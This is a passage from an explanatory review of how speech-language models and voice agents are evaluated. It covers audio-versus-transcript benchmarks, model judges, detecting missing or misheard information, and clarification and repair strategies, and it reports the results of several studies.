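A speech-language model can also recognize a request correctly but fail to follow its instructions. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) separated these abilities by adding written instructions unrelated to the sound. For example, a model might have to transcribe a recording in capital letters or name the speaker's emotion in double quotation marks. Software checked most replies only for whether they followed the added instruction, so a model could pass with a wrong transcription.

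Qwen2-Audio transcribed speech with a word error rate of only 2.7%, but followed 47% of the added instructions. To see whether speech training had weakened a model, Lu and colleagues compared it with the text model it was built on, which received a transcript and labels for the speaker's emotion and gender:

forgetting rate = (speech model's score − text model's score) / text model's score

The model SALMONN followed 37% of instructions, while its text model followed 74%, which gives a forgetting rate of −50%. DeSTA2, which was trained partly on answers from its own text model, lost much less. It followed 89% of instructions, compared with 93% for that text model.

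Qwen2-Audio recognised the speaker's emotion in 67.5% of recordings normally, but in only 39.5% when it was also told to format its answer in a particular way. The recordings were the same both times, so people could misread a low score on a benchmark with strict formatting rules as a sign of poor hearing.

A transcription test doesn't fully isolate hearing, because transcribing is itself an instruction that a model can fail to follow. BLSP-emo had a word error rate of 56% with the ordinary request and 26% when a formatting rule was added. The rule can't have improved the model's hearing, so much of the 56% probably came from replies that weren't proper transcripts. The tested models are old by late 2026 and were given written instructions, so the results don't show how well current voice agents follow spoken ones.

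In τ-Entity, a newer, narrower test that Artificial Analysis also runs, an agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as a date, an email address or the name of a medicine. The agent can ask for a spelling or read the detail back. It passes only if it records the exact value in all three versions of the call, one with ordinary audio, one with heavy line noise and one with heavy speech effects. The agent has little to reason about beyond when to check, so a failure is much stronger evidence of a misheard value than a failed airline booking is.

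### Can a judge hear what a caller hears?

A judge that listens to the audio instead of reading a transcript might solve many of these problems. In MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues had three speech-capable models judge spoken replies in multi-turn conversations, and compared their verdicts with those of human listeners. Each reply had to meet seven to nine criteria, such as being relevant or taking account of a background sound.

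The scores depended heavily on the judge. People and GPT-4o Realtime itself both gave GPT-4o Realtime's replies an average of 77 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 70 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo gave them 84. Qwen-Omni-Turbo also barely distinguished between the better systems, scoring six of them between 82 and 84, while people scored the same six between 69 and 77.

The judges did worst on things that a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice and background sounds. When they listened to the audio, their rankings had almost no correlation with human ones. When Du and colleagues gave them transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", the correlation often rose above 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. The judge then relies on the notes instead of the audio, so the score won't reflect any cue that the notes omit.

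Judges comparing two replies tended to prefer the longer one. People preferred the longer reply 13 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo preferred it 17 points more often. Du and colleagues write that all the model judges favoured length more strongly than people did, but their own figures show only a 4-point preference for Gemini. This preference may not all be bias, since longer replies may sometimes have been better. It is still a concern for phone calls, because callers have to listen to every extra sentence.

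## What does replacing speech with transcripts reveal?

If a voice agent fails a task when given audio but completes it when given an accurate transcript of the same words, it was capable of the task and something about the speech caused the failure. Researchers recently made this comparison on multi-turn conversations, where the agent has to remember what the caller said earlier as well as understand the latest request. They found that the model that performed best with transcripts performed worst with audio.

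### Recorded conversations with pass-or-fail criteria

The conversations come from *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at the data company Scale AI. It has 452 English conversations, about 15 hours of recordings from 47 people who improvised around a general plan instead of reading a script. Each conversation tests one of four abilities. The counts are from Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* page.

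| Ability | Example of what the model must do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | Leave nuts out of a recipe because the user mentioned an allergy earlier | 132 |
| Instruction retention | Keep answering each question with one counterargument and one follow-up question | 120 |
| Self-coherence | Keep a hiking menu at the 3,000 to 3,500 calories it recommended, after the user swaps some of the foods | 83 |
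| Voice editing | Note down six yuccas when the user says four and then changes it to six | 117 |

Every model receives the same conversation, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier replies as text, and produces only the final reply. If each model gave its own earlier replies, the user's recorded follow-ups might no longer make sense. A language model checks the text of the final reply against yes-or-no criteria written for that conversation, and the reply passes only if it meets all of them.

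In one conversation, a woman books a resort in the Bahamas, says she will arrive on the 14th, and later moves her checkout to the Monday before Thanksgiving. The reply must give check-in as Friday, November 14 and checkout as Monday, November 24. All five models got the checkout date wrong. Two said November 25, which would have been correct in 2024, and two said November 20, which would have been correct in 2023. These four may have heard her correctly but used the wrong year's calendar. Giving them a transcript would help settle this, because a model that used the wrong calendar would probably make the same mistake when reading her words.

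Gosai and colleagues compared giving a model audio directly with using a cascade, where the same model received transcripts from the Whisper recogniser. They reported results separately for 67 conversations that contain interruptions or depend on a sound. In one of these, something buzzes while the user mentions "one of these cool things" from the drugstore, and the model must later identify the item as an electric toothbrush or razor.

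| Conversations passed | Most conversations (385): audio | Most conversations (385): cascade | Sounds or interruptions (67): audio | Sounds or interruptions (67): cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 42% | 46% | 31% | 31% |

The two Pro models did better with audio than with Whisper's transcripts, even on conversations where the words should have been enough. But Whisper's mistakes also affect a cascade's score, so the comparison can't show how well the models would have done with accurate text.

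The pass rates are low partly by design. The speakers talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped once the model had failed, so every conversation in the benchmark includes at least one failure by an audio model. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often voice agents fail in ordinary use, and they may slightly exaggerate how much worse related models do with audio than with transcripts.

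### From first place to last

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) adds the accurate transcripts. Its benchmark, Omnilingua-AudioMC, uses 354 of the conversations, with 1,404 criteria, in English and nine other languages. The researchers left out the 42 conversations that depend on background sounds, 49 with defects and seven that they could not reproduce reliably in every language.

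The English audio consists of the original recordings. For the other languages, the researchers translated what the users said and used a speech synthesiser to read the translations aloud. The reference transcripts keep the hesitations and corrections. If a user says "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5", a transcript that gave only the final 5 would remove part of the model's task, which is to work out which number the user settled on.

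The table shows the share of conversations each model passed, averaged over the ten languages, and how much audio changed its score in different languages.

| Model | Reference transcript | Audio | Change, by language (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | −35 to −25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | −15 to −3 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | −3 to +3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | −12 to −3 |
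| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4% | 42.4% | −14 to +1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1% | 38.1% | −7 to +1 |

Of the six models, Meta's Muse-Spark ranked first with transcripts but last with audio, so choosing a voice agent's model by transcript score would have meant picking the one that did worst with speech. Qwen3.8 ranked third with transcripts but first with audio in all ten languages.

A model's best language with transcripts can be one of its worst with audio. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.5% of Chinese conversations when it read transcripts, its highest rate in any language, but 50.8% when it heard audio, its second-lowest.

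Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so the ranking benefits their employer. But the original recordings and criteria came from Scale AI, and the judge was OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had another OpenAI model judge all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to audio, and it agreed with o4-mini on 94.5% of the criteria.

### Lost successes behind a small gap

Qwen3.8's average fell by less than a point, but this doesn't mean that it could do everything with audio that it could do with a transcript. An average stays the same if a model fails some criteria it used to meet and meets an equal number that it used to fail. The researchers therefore followed each criterion from one version to the other and calculated how many of the transcript successes survived in audio:

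survival rate = criteria met both ways / (criteria met both ways + criteria met only with the transcript)

Each model had about 14,000 results, one for each criterion in each language.

| Model | Met both ways | Met only with the transcript | Met only with audio | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 11,270 | 762 | 674 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10,920 | 1,169 | 498 | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10,416 | 1,169 | 637 | 89.9% |
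| Qwen3.5 Omni | 9,302 | 1,046 | 952 | 89.9% |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 9,724 | 1,295 | 778 | 88.2% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 8,275 | 3,747 | 482 | 68.8% |

Qwen3.8 lost 762 successes and gained 674, a net loss of 88, or 0.6% of the total. The gains don't help the callers affected by the losses, such as one whose allergy the agent forgets. The losses also varied by language. On inference memory, Qwen3.8 kept 93% of its successes in Chinese but only 78% in Vietnamese.

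Only 57% of Muse-Spark's successes on instruction retention and 61% on inference memory survived the switch from text to audio, compared with 85% on self-coherence. Self-coherence depends mainly on the assistant's earlier turns, which every model receives as text in both versions. Instructions and personal details come from the user's turns, which change to audio. An older study, *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (2025), similarly found that voice models recalled their own earlier statements better than the user's.

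A model can meet a criterion on one attempt and miss it on the next, so not every lost success is due to speech. The researchers ran each version only once. For Qwen3.8, the verdict changed on 10% of the criteria between transcript and audio. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the criteria when grading identical replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of Qwen3.8's 762 lost successes are therefore probably noise. Running the transcript version twice would show how many verdicts change when the input stays the same.

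### Transcribing the earlier turns or the last one

The researchers next looked for the part of a conversation where audio hurts performance most. They gave the model the user's earlier turns as either audio or a transcript, and did the same with the final turn, which makes four combinations. In one version of the Bahamas booking, the model gets the turns about the 12th and the 14th as a transcript and the final request to change the checkout date as audio. In another, the formats are reversed.

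Each model wrote these transcripts itself from the audio, so unlike the accurate transcripts, they included any mistakes it made. The researchers used the same text in every combination that called for a transcript.

| Conversations passed | All audio | Earlier turns transcribed | Last turn transcribed | All transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 32.4% | 52.5% | 38.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 60.1% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
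| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 42.4% | 45.1% | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 38.1% | 39.8% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.2% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 58.8% |

Transcribing the earlier turns raised Muse-Spark's score by 20.1 points, while transcribing the last turn raised it by 6.2. The difference between these gains (95% interval of about 10 to 17 points) is unlikely to be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gains were 5.7 and 2.8 points. Transcribing the earlier turns helped both models more than transcribing the last turn in all ten languages.

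The last turn still mattered in some conversations. Counting each language version separately, Muse-Spark failed 1,270 conversations with audio that it passed with the reference transcript. Of these, it passed 523 only when it read the earlier turns as text, 151 only when it read the last turn as text, and 285 with either change. Neither change alone was enough for the other 311.

Neither change helped Qwen3.8 on average. When it read its own transcripts of every turn, it passed about half of the conversations it had lost with audio, but failed at least as many others that it had passed. This is another sign that many of its lost successes were borderline cases.

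### Why would a model do better with its own transcript?

Muse-Spark produced its transcripts from the same audio it had handled poorly, so they cannot contain more information about what the user said than the recordings do. Its improvement must come from how it uses that information.

Muse-Spark passed 64.0% of conversations with accurate transcripts, 58.6% with its own transcripts and 32.4% with audio. Mistakes in its transcripts can therefore account for about 5 of the 32 points it lost between accurate transcripts and audio. It regained the other 26 when it worked from its own transcripts instead of audio. Muse-Spark can evidently recognise most of what users say, so a better recogniser alone would not solve its problem. With transcripts from a separate recogniser, Gemini 3.5 Flash, it passed 61.9%, only 3 points more than with its own.

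However, a correct transcript doesn't show that the model also recognises the words while answering. It might correctly write "the 12th" when transcribing is its only job, but miss the correction when it has to take in a whole conversation and plan a reply. That would still be a failure of hearing.

Writing a transcript also gives the model an extra pass over the audio, so some of the gain could come from that pass and not from the text. A useful control would be to let the model listen to every turn twice before answering. The cause could also be more mundane, such as how Meta's service handles several recordings in one request. Because the experiment changes only the input, it can't distinguish between these possibilities and explanations of the modality gap that involve the model's internals. For example, *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that the right answer forms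 inside a model less often when a question is spoken.

Other experiments also suggest that a model benefits from its own transcripts mainly when it handles audio badly. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports that transcribing first consistently helped Gemini 3.1 Pro with recordings such as lectures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already covered more of the content when working from audio, improved less. Its answers became less faithful to the source on one of five recordings.

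Transcribing speech loses useful information when the sound itself matters. *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-Omni the same excerpts from long recordings, either as audio or as transcripts the model had made itself. On questions about what people said, the model did about as well with transcripts as with audio, but on questions about sounds and voices it scored 8.6 points higher with audio. Adding written descriptions of the sounds to the transcripts nearly closed this gap. Omnilingua-AudioMC left out the conversations that depend on background sounds, so its scores can't show most of this loss.

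For a model like Muse-Spark, a developer could keep the caller's latest turn as audio and store the earlier ones as text. The agent could transcribe each turn while its reply was playing, so the caller might not wait any longer. A doubtful "yes" in the latest turn would keep its tone, but a misheard date would stay in the history for the rest of the call, as it does in a cascade. With Qwen3.8, this extra work would bring no benefit.

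### Are earlier turns harder, or are there just more of them?

Muse-Spark gains more from transcripts of the earlier turns (20.1 points) than from a transcript of the last turn alone (6.2 points), but this may be because the earlier turns contain much more speech. The benchmark has 1,827 user turns in 354 conversations, or about 5.2 each, so transcribing the earlier turns replaces about four recordings instead of one. Spread evenly over those turns, Muse-Spark's gain is about 5 points per turn, slightly less than its gain from the last turn. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain is about 1.4 points per earlier turn, against 2.8 for the last. The effects of single turns may not add up, but these figures are not evidence that an earlier turn is harder to use than the last one.

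The amount of audio may well be the problem. In Audio MultiChallenge, the number of turns made little difference to scores, but average success on self-coherence fell from 33% when the user had spoken for less than a minute to 20% when they had spoken for three to five minutes. Instruction retention did not get worse with more audio, though, so the evidence is mixed. Transcribing only one earlier turn, as long as the last turn, would be a fairer test of memory.

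Nine of the ten languages also rely on synthetic speech. To test its effect, the researchers reran the English conversations with a synthetic voice. Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a point of their results on the human recordings, while Qwen3.5 scored 4.5 points lower. This is reassuring about English, but the synthesiser may be worse in Thai or Vietnamese, where some models' scores fell the most. Real speech could also be harder than synthetic speech. In a similar comparison by Gosai and colleagues, GPT Realtime passed 24% of the human recordings and 29% of the synthetic versions, although those versions were based on Whisper's transcripts, which may have left out some of the hesitations.

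The experiment tests only how models handle spoken input, because the judge reads their replies as text. Testing their spoken output as well would require the four-way comparison of written and spoken questions and answers. The assistant's earlier replies are also fixed and correct, but on a real call, an agent that misheard the departure date in the second turn might repeat the mistake in the third, giving the caller a chance to correct it. The criteria require the right details in the final reply, so a model that was unsure of the checkout date and asked the caller to confirm it would fail, just like one that guessed wrong.

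## What do voice agents do when they have not heard enough?

If a burst of noise covers the street number in a parcel request, a voice agent can guess the number, ask for it or pass the caller to a person. In tests from 2026, speech-language models usually answered as though they had heard everything. Commercial voice agents checked many of the details they took down, but when a detail was wrong, checking it usually didn't correct it.

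### What an unsure agent can do

| Choice | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and act | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo, as in a search for flights | A wrong action that the caller may not notice |
| Act, and mention the value in passing ("What size is the parcel for 15 Oak Street?") | The agent is fairly sure | No extra turn, but the caller has to catch the mistake |
| Ask for a full repeat | Noise spoiled most of the request | The caller says everything again, including the parts the agent had right |
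| Ask a targeted question ("What is the street number?") | One detail is missing | One short turn, and the agent must know which detail it lacks |
| Read the value back and wait for a yes | The next step is a payment or a booking | One turn, and "fifteen" and "fifty" still sound alike |
| Ask for the spelling | The detail is an unusual name, an email address or a code | A slow exchange in which the agent can mishear letters too |
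| Hand over to a person | Several attempts have failed | Waiting time for the caller and staff time for the company |

The best question depends on why the agent is unsure. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bad sound from unfamiliar words. If noise or a dropout spoiled the sound, the agent should ask the caller to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the sound is clear but the recogniser doesn't know the word, as with a rare surname, the agent should ask for the spelling, because a repeat will probably produce the same mistake.

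An agent can choose among these options only if something alerts it to the problem. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, distinguish *non-understandings*, where a system gets no interpretation, from *misunderstandings*, where it gets a wrong one. In the 449 sessions they studied, a system for booking conference rooms failed to interpret 17% of what users said and misinterpreted another 13.5%.

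Systems of that time often followed a fixed rule for non-understandings: apologise and repeat the question, then offer more help, then transfer the caller after a third failure in a row. This rule doesn't help with misunderstandings, because the system can't tell that one has happened. Today's language models can find some interpretation for almost any input, so misunderstandings probably make up more of the problem now. Agents may not ask a question even when something has obviously gone wrong, as when SpeechGym agents kept repeating a failed lookup.

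### Do models notice that the answer is missing?

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when noise covers the answer to a question about a recording. It used 1,000 questions about short spoken dialogues and 1,000 about longer, acoustically harder recordings. Each recording had three versions: the original, a copy with noise over an unimportant word such as "the", and a copy with noise over the answer.

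In one dialogue, the first speaker likes Miami and asks which city the other likes most. The second replies, "Boston is my favorite city." All four models shown answered correctly when "Boston" was audible. When noise covered the word, Audio Flamingo 3 answered Miami, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered Michigan, GPT-4o answered Paris and Gemini 2.5 answered London.

The scoring has two parts. Competence (C) is the share of correct answers on the two versions that still contain the answer. Repair (R) applies to the third version, where a language model acting as judge gives each reply one of three marks:

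- 1 if the reply recognises that information is missing from the audio
- 0.5 for a general refusal, such as "I don't know"
- 0 for any guess, even a correct one

Huang and colleagues combine the two in an Evaluability Awareness and Repair (EAR) score:

EAR = 2 × C × R / (C + R)

The EAR score is the harmonic mean of competence and repair, so it stays low unless both are high. On the short dialogues, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.3 for competence and 1.0 for repair, which gives it an EAR score of 2.0. An ordinary average would give it 39.

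| Model | Short dialogues: competence | Short dialogues: repair | Longer recordings: competence | Longer recordings: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 40.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
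| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 10.1 |

Models that answered questions well did not necessarily notice when they had not heard enough. Gemini 2.5 was the best on short dialogues, but its repair score fell from 63.0 to 11.2 on longer recordings, where GPT-4o did better. Qwen2-Audio scored 37.7, but it answered only 5.5% of the answerable questions, so it may have been declining almost everything.

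The judge's instructions give a full repair score to a reply that attributes the problem to missing audio, even if the reply doesn't ask for anything. Huang and colleagues also list Audio Flamingo 3's statement that a speaker's favourite food "is not mentioned in the audio" as a good response. But a caller who had just said "fifteen" and was told they hadn't mentioned a number would not learn that noise was the problem.

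The test also gave models little reason to ask for clarification. A written prompt told them to answer a question about a recording of other people, who could not repeat the missing word. The results are therefore better evidence of whether models detect a missing word than of whether they would ask a caller to repeat it.

Models detected large gaps more readily than small ones. When Huang and colleagues extended the noise to cover more of the speech around the answer, most models' EAR scores rose substantially. The difficulty with small gaps is discouraging for voice agents, since an unheard street number or flight-number digit leaves only a small gap in an otherwise clear sentence. Telling models to transcribe the recording before answering had small and inconsistent effects.

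### Questions that the recording never answers

Information can also be missing because the speaker never gave it, as when a caller asks for a delivery to Oak Street but forgets to give the house number. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2-Audio and on a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5. They instructed both systems to say so if the audio did not contain the answer.

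In the first test, which used a synthetic voice, the cascade seemed to have a clear advantage. It made up answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% for Qwen2-Audio. Without the instruction, Qwen2-Audio made up answers to 92.5% of them. For example, when asked who printed Luther's writings of 1521, it named Johann Gutenberg, who had died in 1468.

The researchers then used recordings of 40 people reading aloud, with unanswerable questions that human writers had designed to look answerable. The cascade now made up answers to 67.7% of these, and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%. The cascade wrongly refused to answer 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

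To find out which change mattered, Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. Switching to human voices raised the cascade's rate of made-up answers from 11.1% to 65.9%. Qwen2-Audio's rate went from 78.6% to 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cascade's low rate on the synthetic readings had depended on a voice that was easy for Whisper to transcribe.

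The researchers don't explain why a worse transcript leads the language model to invent more. Perhaps a garbled passage looks as though it might contain the answer, while a clean one plainly doesn't. A company that tests its agent's caution only with synthetic callers could get a badly misleading result. Both systems are small and old by late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to current products.

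### Can software notice on the model's behalf?

Models are poor at predicting whether they will transcribe speech reliably. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) played increasingly noisy speech to Qwen2-Audio and asked it to predict whether it would transcribe each recording reliably. It usually answered yes, even when it got many words wrong. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example helped only in some cases.

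Stronger instructions can make a model refuse too often. In *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a hand-written instruction made Qwen2.5-Omni guess less when the audio was missing or very noisy, but it also made models refuse up to 33.4% of questions about clean audio. Trained prompts, which are adjustable numbers added to the model's input instead of written words, worked much better. Models answered at most 6.7% of questions when the audio was fully masked and refused fewer than 0.3% when it was clean. But training had included the same kinds of masking and noise, so the result doesn't show whether the models would notice an unfamiliar problem.

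Asking the model the same question several times, and treating varied answers as a sign that it is unsure, doesn't help much either. Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten replies to each unanswerable question, and for 92% of the questions all ten got the same verdict. A measure of how much the replies varied was no better than chance at predicting which questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway.

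The model's internal state was more informative. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that reads this state before the model writes its first word. Given two unanswerable questions, one that the model would answer and one that it would decline, the best probe correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time. The plausible range is wide, from 67% to 86%, because the model declined only 25 of the 235 questions. The 77% is also probably too high, because it is the best result from 16 versions of the probe.

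A voice agent could consult such a probe before replying and ask a question when the risk is high, but nobody has shown that this works. Nesterenko and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, so their experiment doesn't measure how often it would needlessly interrupt a caller whose request was complete.

Javadi and colleagues built a detector for poor audio rather than missing information. It uses the output of the model's audio encoder to sort recordings into four classes by expected word error rate: 0%, up to 10%, 10% to 30%, and over 30%. It scored 78 out of 100 on unfamiliar voices and noises, compared with 66 for the best alternative, which used the model's own word probabilities. The detector adds almost no computing time because the encoder has to run anyway.

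The classes depend on the share of wrong words, so they are a poor warning of errors in key entities. A wrong street number would count as moderate damage in the short parcel request but as minor damage in a long one. The researchers also left out recordings that the model transcribed badly without any noise, so the detector learned about noise and echo but not about rare surnames.

Peng and colleagues look for errors word by word, which gives an agent something specific to ask about. On clear recordings of financial calls, low scores on a recogniser's ordinary confidence measure flagged only 24% of the wrong words, while their detectors flagged 58%. Both methods wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words. On clear accented speech, the detection rates were 13% and 39%. The detectors' advantage varied on speech unlike the training data, and on one such set they found 44% of the errors while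 confidence scores found 75%.

The researchers then let GPT-5.2 ask up to three rounds of questions about the flagged words, with another copy of GPT-5.2 playing the user. On noisy financial speech, WER fell from 17.6% to 12.1%. On Indian-accented English, it fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, but only to 5.2% when the simulated user's replies kept the original accent. On clean read speech, asking questions worked no better than having a language model correct the transcript once without user input.

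### Checking a value without correcting it

In τ-Elicitation, Ray and Barres had voice agents phone customers for one missing detail and save exactly the right value, as in τ-Entity. The 200 tasks cover ten kinds of detail, including dates, names, email addresses and medicines. A text agent completed all 200, so the task itself is easy.

The simulated caller is more helpful than most real callers. It gives the value when asked, spells accurately and corrects any mistake the agent reads back. The researchers ran every task in three environments: an ordinary call, a call with heavy background noise and dropouts, and a call with interruptions and restarts. They also tried two sets of instructions. One suggested letter-by-letter checks when the agent was unsure but let it decide whether to use them. The other required the agent to ask, spell or read back, correct, confirm and only then save.

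| Result | Agent decides when to check | Agent follows the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one ordinary call, average of all systems | 54% | 79% |
| Success in all three environments, lowest to highest system | 14–41% | 37–54% |

The protocol helped every system and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Even with it, the best system saved the right value in all three environments for only about half the tasks.

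The test is harsh because it requires three successes. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, set to its highest reasoning effort, succeeded on about 76% of ordinary calls with the protocol. When the researchers repeated the ordinary call three times, it succeeded all three times on 51.5% of tasks. When the noisy and interrupted calls replaced two of the repeats, this fell to 38.5%. Inconsistency between attempts therefore lowered the model's score more than the difficult conditions did.

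An agent can fail to check a risky value, or check it and still save the wrong one. Ray and Barres give rates for both failures, from calls where the agents made their own decisions. Multiplying these rates shows roughly what happened to every 100 values that an agent first took down wrongly.

| System | Not checked | Checked but still wrong | Checked and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning effort | 34 | 48 | 18 |
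| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| Grok Voice | 6 | 71 | 23 |

GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini checked about 65% of the values they got wrong and about 50% of those they got right, so their checks were somewhat targeted at risky values. Grok checked nearly every value but corrected about the same share of its errors as Gemini. More checking alone would therefore leave most errors uncorrected.

Grok still had the highest success rate, probably because it made fewer initial errors. Its first version of a value was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 65% for Gemini and 69% for GPT-Realtime-2.

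Checks often failed because the agent insisted on the wrong value or invented another one. Wrong values were corrected in 35% of cases when the agent used both spelling and a read-back, in about a quarter when it used only one, and in 10% when it used neither. The agents chose which method to use, and they may skip spelling in the calls where they are most confused, so these figures don't prove that using both causes more corrections.

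No agent checked more often with the caller voice it handled worst, either, even though each system's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with that voice than with its best. Success rates didn't detectably change when callers restarted their spelling or said "zed" for Z. When the agent chose its own checks, mispronounced values added about 26 seconds to a call, again with no clear effect on the outcome.

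Without the protocol, agents got dates right in all three environments 60% of the time, phone numbers 47%, email addresses 8% and medicines 2%. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which limits what the agent could have heard. Medicines come from a known list, but the agents never saw it. Giving them the list might help, as it does for speech recognisers.

A database can catch errors that an agent misses. In calls that collected two or three details, Ray and Barres had the software check each value straight away and let the agent try again after an error. The share of calls with every value right rose from 64% to 82%. A company can check an account number it already holds this way, but not a new delivery address.

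### Scoring a question and a lucky guess

A test that looks only at the final result can reward guessing. Ivry and colleagues guard against this with their rule that any forbidden action fails the attempt. The rule is part of TRACE, a procedure named after its five steps:

1. **Task:** define the goal and the forbidden actions. The goal is one active order for 15 Oak Street, and the agent may not guess the number or place a wrong order.
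2. **Recording:** choose the original speech and mark where "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics:** replace that word with silence in a copy, and check that nothing else reveals the number.
4. **Comparison:** run the same agent on both versions, each time in a fresh conversation.
5. **Effects:** count completed tasks, forbidden actions, recoveries and extra turns for the user.

They illustrate the scoring with ten recordings, each tested in both versions. All the numbers are hypothetical.

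| Audio | What happens | Conversations | Correct order at the end | Success | Extra user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent places the correct order at once | 9 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Original | The agent places a wrong order, then replaces it after the user objects | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Number removed | The agent asks, gets the number and places the correct order | 6 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
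| Number removed | The agent asks, but the user refuses to continue | 2 | No | No | 1 |
| Number removed | The agent guesses 15 without asking | 2 | Yes | No | 0 |

When the number is missing, success falls from nine conversations in ten to six in ten, and the average number of extra turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Checking only the final order would show a smaller fall, from ten in ten to eight in ten, because it would count the two lucky guesses as successes. In a test where the answer is always 15, an agent that always guessed 15 would get a perfect score on that check without asking.

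The 60% also includes two users who gave up after a reasonable question, so it doesn't measure only the agent's judgement. TRACE therefore reports recovery separately. The agent in the example attempted eight recoveries and completed six, or 75%.

A developer could use the same comparison to choose between two questions, such as "Can you repeat everything?" and "What is the street number?" Ivry and colleagues suggest this but have not yet tested TRACE on real agents. Their example adds no noise to the user's replies. In τ-Elicitation, the replies came over the same bad line as the original value, so an agent that asked the right question could still mishear the answer.

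### How people respond to being misheard

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon's Alexa in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. An added recorder captured each exchange and the ten seconds after it. In about a third of the 632 errors the researchers found, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but misread the intent. In about a fifth, it missed, cut short or mistranscribed what the person said.

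One man asked Alexa about Joe Biden's family and parents. It transcribed "Joe Biden's family" as "virus family" and described a tropical virus. When he told it that it had done "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you", Alexa didn't pick that up either.

People mostly responded by trying again. Repetition was the most common strategy, with 373 cases, and it often led to another error. If each chain of retries counts as one problem, people had 346 problems and eventually solved 46% of them. In 108 cases, the person didn't try again. People showed no clear improvement over four weeks of practice.

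Participants noticed about 80% of the breakdowns, but apart from attempts at correction, they reacted aloud to only 14% of the errors. They said "no" 27 times. An agent that waits for a complaint will therefore miss most of its mistakes. A repeated request is a much more common sign that something went wrong. Some people may also see no point in correcting a machine. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) describes research in which users made fewer corrections because they thought the assistant wouldn't understand them.

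Alexa started the repair after only 29 of the 632 errors, and people resolved those errors notably more often than the ones they had to handle on their own. This suggests that asking may help, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Alexa asked mainly when a request was obviously unfinished, which is easy to fix. This version of Alexa was also much less capable than the agents of late 2026.

The wording of a question matters as well. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze had eight people guide eight others around a simulated campus. The guides couldn't hear the travellers and instead read a speech recogniser's output, with less certain words in paler type. About 42% of the words were wrong, but the pairs still completed 80% of the tasks within ten minutes, and the guides seldom acted on a wrong interpretation.

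When the guides couldn't make sense of a transcript, they told the traveller so only about a third of the time. Otherwise they carried on with the directions or asked a question about the task, such as what the traveller could see. These questions helped the guides better understand what the traveller said next. Travellers who were told that the guide hadn't understood felt less successful. In interviews, most travellers said the guides had almost always understood them.

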